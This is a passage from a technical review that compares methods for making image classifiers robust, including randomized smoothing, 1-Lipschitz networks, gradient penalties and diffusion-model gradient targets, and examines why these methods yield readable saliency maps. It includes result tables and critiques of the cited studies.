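In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether following these gradients changes an image as it does for adversarially trained networks. They smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they used PGD to raise the score of a chosen class within an ℓ2 distance of 40, averaging 20 noisy gradients at each step. The altered images took on recognizable features of the target class. With an ordinary network, the same procedure only made the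 images grainy.

Kaur and colleagues also generated pictures of chosen classes, starting from random blurry images. The results resembled the right objects but were often incoherent, as in a picture of a solar dish that contained several overlapping dishes. With noise at $\sigma = 1$, the procedure tended to produce a single object, while at $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered the object's features across the image. They judged all of this by eye. They averaged class scores rather than probabilities because this produced better-looking pictures, so the gradients they followed are not exactly those of the classifier with the guarantee.

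The base network had also trained on noise, which could explain part of the result. Gong and colleagues tried noisy training without averaging the gradients afterwards. The maps were cleaner than after standard training but much worse than after adversarial training.

The two-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1) shows why random noise has a weaker effect than an attack. At the image (0.5, 0.5), noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ raises the average loss by only about 0.006, because its effects on the margin mostly cancel. An ℓ2 attack of length 0.14, the typical length of this noise, raises the loss by 0.131, about 22 times as much. Noise therefore has to be much larger to have a similar effect. On a 224 × 224 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of 194, while the usual ℓ2 training budget is 3.

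### Networks that can't react quickly

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves, so $|f(x) - f(z)| \le \|x - z\|_2$ for all inputs. Engineers can guarantee this for a whole network by making every layer 1-Lipschitz. If the sign of the network's score decides between two classes, no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|$ can change the predicted class. For example, if $f(x) = 0.8$, no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can change it.

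Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, built such networks with nearly orthogonal weight matrices and an activation function that sorts pairs of numbers instead of cutting off negative ones. They trained them with labels of +1 and −1 to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y=-1}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y=+1}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ m - y f(x))\right]$$

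The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes apart. The third penalizes images with a margin below $m$. Because the score can't rise by more than the distance the input moves, the network can only separate the classes by using all the distance between them.

This links the loss to optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. A transport plan pairs each image of one class with an image of the other. Serrurier and colleagues proved that the gradient of the optimal $f$ at an image points along the line to its partner. For example, if the images of one class are copies of the other class's images with the same bright spot added, the gradient is nonzero only in the pixels of that spot. When there is a gap between the classes and $m$ is small enough, the point $x - f(x)\nabla_x f(x)$ also lies on the decision boundary and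 is the nearest adversarial example. An attack on such a network therefore moves an image part of the way toward a typical image of the other class.

They compared these networks with unconstrained ones of similar design. To score fidelity, they replaced groups of pixels with noise and correlated the drop in the model's output with those pixels' importance in the map. Their instability score is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images, so lower is better. The table shows both scores for plain gradient maps.

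| Dataset | Fidelity, unconstrained | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, unconstrained | Instability, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The constrained networks did better in every row, though only slightly in fidelity on cats and dogs. A perfect map would have a fidelity near 1, so even the best values are low. The constrained networks' maps also matched the image regions that people consider important more closely than the maps of more than 100 other networks did.

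Serrurier and colleagues' ImageNet results don't fit their claim that averaging is unnecessary for these networks because plain gradients and SmoothGrad give practically the same map. The plain gradient's fidelity was 0.240 and SmoothGrad's was 0.001, a difference that nearly identical maps couldn't produce. The distance between the two maps was only about 14% smaller than in the unconstrained network. On Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, however, the distance shrank greatly.

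The constraint lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75% to 67%, or to 70% with twice as many parameters, and training took three to six times as long. In the study by Nourelahi and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a similar ResNet-50 by 20 percentage points. The smaller drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily make the constraint a better trade-off, because the two networks may resist attacks of very different sizes.

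### Choosing what the attacker pays for

Gong and colleagues kept the attacker but changed the rules. Instead of a fixed budget, their attacker pays a price $h(\delta)$ for each perturbation. To first order, the training objective becomes

$$\max_\delta\left[L(x+\delta) - h(\delta)\right] \approx L(x) + h^*(g), \qquad h^*(g) = \max_\delta\left[\delta^\top g - h(\delta)\right]$$

where $g$ is the input gradient of the loss. The function $h^*$, known as the Fenchel conjugate of $h$, extends the dual norm to general penalties. A trainer can therefore choose a penalty for the gradient first and then work out which attacker imposes it. With the price $\|\delta\|_2^2/(4\varepsilon)$, the attacker's best move is $\delta = 2\varepsilon g$, which raises the objective by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2^2$. That is the penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, reached through an attack.

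The table shows some results for EfficientNets on ImageNette. The first column lists the penalty strengths. DiffROAR, the retraining score of Shah and colleagues, is in percentage points, and higher is better.

| Penalty on the gradient | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.465 | 1.81 | 89.04% |
| ℓ1, 0.01 | 0.567 | 2.95 | 90.46% |
| ℓ1, 0.10 | 0.655 | 1.97 | 78.85% |
| Patch by patch, 0.10 | 0.501 | 2.57 | 86.83% |
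| Patch by patch, 1.00 | 0.527 | 0.40 | 83.80% |
| ℓ1 (0.01) and squared ℓ2 (0.05) | 0.574 | 3.24 | 87.67% |

The weakest ℓ1 version made the maps sparser and improved the retraining score without reducing accuracy. Its budget was tiny, less than one brightness step if it applied to the normalized pixel values, as seems likely. Stronger ℓ1 training made the maps sparser still, but the retraining score fell almost back to its starting value and accuracy dropped by 10 points. Sparser maps are therefore not necessarily more faithful. Strong patch-by-patch training had a lower retraining score than standard training.

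In a second test, Gong and colleagues used artificial images in which they knew which pixels distinguished the classes. With the combined penalty, the share of highlighted pixels that distinguished the classes rose from 16% to 31%, and the share of distinguishing pixels that the map highlighted rose from 44% to 66%.

They also argue that their method makes maps sparser without reducing fidelity, whereas cleaning up a map afterwards does reduce it. Removing the small values from a standard network's map lowered a deletion-type fidelity score by up to 36%, and a more elaborate clean-up method lowered it by up to 46%. Their own method doesn't lower the score because the score uses the plain gradient as its reference, and they display the plain gradient. This is an advantage over editing the map, but it doesn't show that their network's gradient is more faithful than the standard network's.

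Their comparison of training procedures is more useful for the question of cause. With the ℓ1 version, training with seven attack steps gave less sparse maps than training with one. Adding momentum, which makes an attack stronger, hardly changed the maps. So the sparsity of these maps does not come from the thoroughness of PGD.

When Gong and colleagues dropped the attacker and added the penalty directly to the loss, the maps stayed unstructured. This conflicts with the success of gradient penalties elsewhere. ReLU can't be the cause, since EfficientNets normally use a smooth activation. Gong and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to optimize, which fits reports of delicate training on ImageNet. Their evidence is a handful of example maps, which show that a direct penalty can fail in practice but don't establish that it can't work.

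### Training for readable gradients

All these methods aim at robustness or small gradients and get readable maps as a result. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the order. They trained networks to have readable gradients, without any perturbed images, and then attacked them. For each image $x$ and each class $t$, they supplied a target direction $g_t(x)$ and minimized

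$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_t\left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x z_t(x),\ g_t(x)\right)\right)$$

The cosine compares only directions, so the new term doesn't directly shrink the gradients. Three of the target directions point from the image to a representative $r_t$ of the class, so $g_t(x) = r_t - x$. The representative is one arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the most similar image in a sample from the class.

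The fourth target comes from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(t\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid t) - \nabla_x\log p(x)$$

A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right, one with the class label and one without. Their difference approximates the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier, which Srinivas and colleagues used to explain why gradients follow the object. The noise level has to be moderate, because the two terms are almost the same at low noise and depend little on the particular image at high noise.

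The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, with AutoAttack for both kinds of attack.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: most similar image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
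| PGD, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training networks to have aligned gradients made them more robust. Networks trained with the diffusion targets came within about 5 percentage points of ℓ2 adversarially trained networks against ℓ2 attacks, and beat them against ℓ∞ attacks, which ℓ2 adversarial training does not use. At twice the ℓ2 budget, their accuracy was 30.43%, compared with 18.81% and 25.26% for the two kinds of PGD training. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients more readable and also made the networks more robust.

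On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 43.53% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for PGD training. On a vision transformer, they gave 61.02% against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 42.99%. PGD training works poorly in both settings, which makes the diffusion targets look better by comparison. Adding the alignment term to TRADES, the adjustable variant of adversarial training, raised its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from 43.54% to 45.78%.

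Ganz and colleagues conclude that readable gradients imply robustness, but the smoothness of their training targets may explain much of the robustness they found. In their simplest targets, the direction $r_t - x$ is the gradient of the score $-\tfrac12\|x - r_t\|_2^2$. If a network matched it exactly in direction and length, the difference between any two class scores would be a linear function of the image, with constant gradient $r_t - r_s$. Such a classifier would be extremely smooth, whether or not people found its gradients readable. Even one arbitrary photograph per class gave 46.63% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks.

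The method trains without adversarial examples but probably doesn't use less compute than adversarial training. It computes an input gradient for every class, or ten per CIFAR-10 image, and then differentiates through all of them. On CIFAR-100, Ganz and colleagues used ten randomly chosen classes per step to limit the computation. The best targets also require a trained diffusion model.

### Copying maps from a robust network

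Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, asked the same question with a design that separates readable gradients from small ones. They took SmoothGrad maps from a network trained with PGD, removed the small values, and trained a new network to imitate the resulting map $I(x)$:

$$L(x,y) - \lambda_d\cos\left(\nabla_x z_y(x),\ I(x)\right) + \lambda_m\|\nabla_x z_y(x)\|_2$$

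The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the map, and the third keeps the gradient short. One control shuffled the pixels of each target map, which destroyed its meaning but left the third term in place. Other experiments used target maps from a standard network, or penalized the gradients of all class scores without a target. The table shows results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with 40 PGD steps.

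| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Shuffled maps | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| SmoothGrad maps of a standard network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Penalty on all class gradients | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Plain gradients of a robust network | 85.39% | 39.93% | 8.20% |
| SmoothGrad maps of a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 80/255 (source of the robust maps) | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

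Shuffled maps raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 by about 28 points, so shorter gradients account for most of the gain. Meaningful maps from the robust network added another 17 points. The 17-point figure is probably too high, because shuffled maps aren't a neutral control: they pull the network toward useless pixels. The meaningful maps added 14 points over the penalty on all class gradients.

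An experiment on MNIST supports the idea that short gradients don't fully explain robustness. As Noack and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the pixels, the network's gradients got shorter, but the network became less robust.

SmoothGrad maps of a standard network worked no better than shuffled ones, although averaging makes such maps look cleaner. Information from an adversarially trained network did help. Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy this network, since the network's SmoothGrad maps worked better than its plain gradients. But the original network stayed more robust on CIFAR-10 than the networks trained to imitate it, and the method can't replace adversarial training because it starts with an adversarially trained network.

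### Adding explanations to adversarial training

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with explicit guidance of the model's explanations. It generates PGD examples and trains the network to keep both its prediction and its Grad-CAM map the same under attack. A guidance term rewards Grad-CAM maps that resemble a gray copy of the photograph, which is used in place of human annotations. Further terms keep the maps small and consistent when training blends two images of the same class.

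The gray copy is a crude guide because it ranks parts of an image by brightness, so a bright sky counts as more important than a black cat. When the team replaced it with human annotations, accuracy on one unfamiliar collection of photographs rose from 39.04% to 45.44%.

The study tested ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. Average accuracy under a PGD attack was 13% after ordinary training and 56% with the full method, which combines adversarial training with a guidance term. Without the guidance term, it was slightly higher, at 58%. The guidance term had a mixed effect on the maps. It raised average comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted region is removed, from 37.4 to 42.0 points. But it worsened average sufficiency from 28.2 to 34.3. Sufficiency measures how much confidence is lost when only the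 highlighted region remains, so lower is better. Training with the guidance term but without the attack gave the best average sufficiency, 20.9.

These results can't show what the method adds to plain PGD training, because even the version without guidance keeps the terms for stable Grad-CAM maps and blended images. Chen and colleagues report a 37% gain in accuracy under attack for 16% more training time. If their training attack uses ten PGD steps, as their test attack does, the 16% can't be relative to ordinary training, because those steps alone would multiply the training time. On the evidence so far, adversarial training by itself leaves Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged, while explicit guidance changes them but doesn't reliably improve them.

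### What the comparison says about the cause

The methods differ in cost and in how well researchers have tested their maps.

| Method | Attacks in training | Cost | Robustness | Evidence about the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Yes | About 8 times ordinary training with seven steps | Highest against the ℓ∞ attacks it trains on | User ratings and many numerical tests |
| Gradient penalty | No | Slightly over 2 times | Close to PGD with smooth activations | Mostly pictures; one failed attempt |
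| Randomized smoothing | No | Many passes per prediction | Provable for small ℓ2 changes | Pictures |
| 1-Lipschitz network | No | 3 to 6 times | Provable for small ℓ2 changes | Fidelity, stability and match with people |
| Diffusion-model targets | No | One input gradient per class, plus a diffusion model | Close to PGD for ℓ2, well below it for ℓ∞ | Pictures |
| Maps from a robust network | Indirectly | PGD training first, then a second network | Below the original network on CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the target maps |

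PGD isn't necessary for readable gradients, since three methods that use neither attacks nor target maps also produce them. Small gradients can't be the whole cause either, since scaling a gradient map down doesn't change how it looks. At the optimum, the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network has length exactly 1 at almost every image, which isn't especially small.

The successful methods all limit how far small changes to an image can move the output relative to the differences between classes. A network under such a limit has to reserve its sensitivity for changes that help it classify, which restates the off-manifold explanation. The most direct support comes from Srinivas and colleagues, who found the same rise and fall in gradient quality with a gradient penalty, noisy training and PGD.

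Sparsity depends on the norm behind the penalty, so an ℓ2 method such as randomized smoothing or a 1-Lipschitz network may give readable maps that aren't sparse. The cause of faithfulness is less certain, because the BlockMNIST test, in which the correct map is known, compared only standard and PGD-trained networks. Running it on smoothed, penalized and 1-Lipschitz networks with similar accuracy under attack would show whether their maps also stop marking the empty block.
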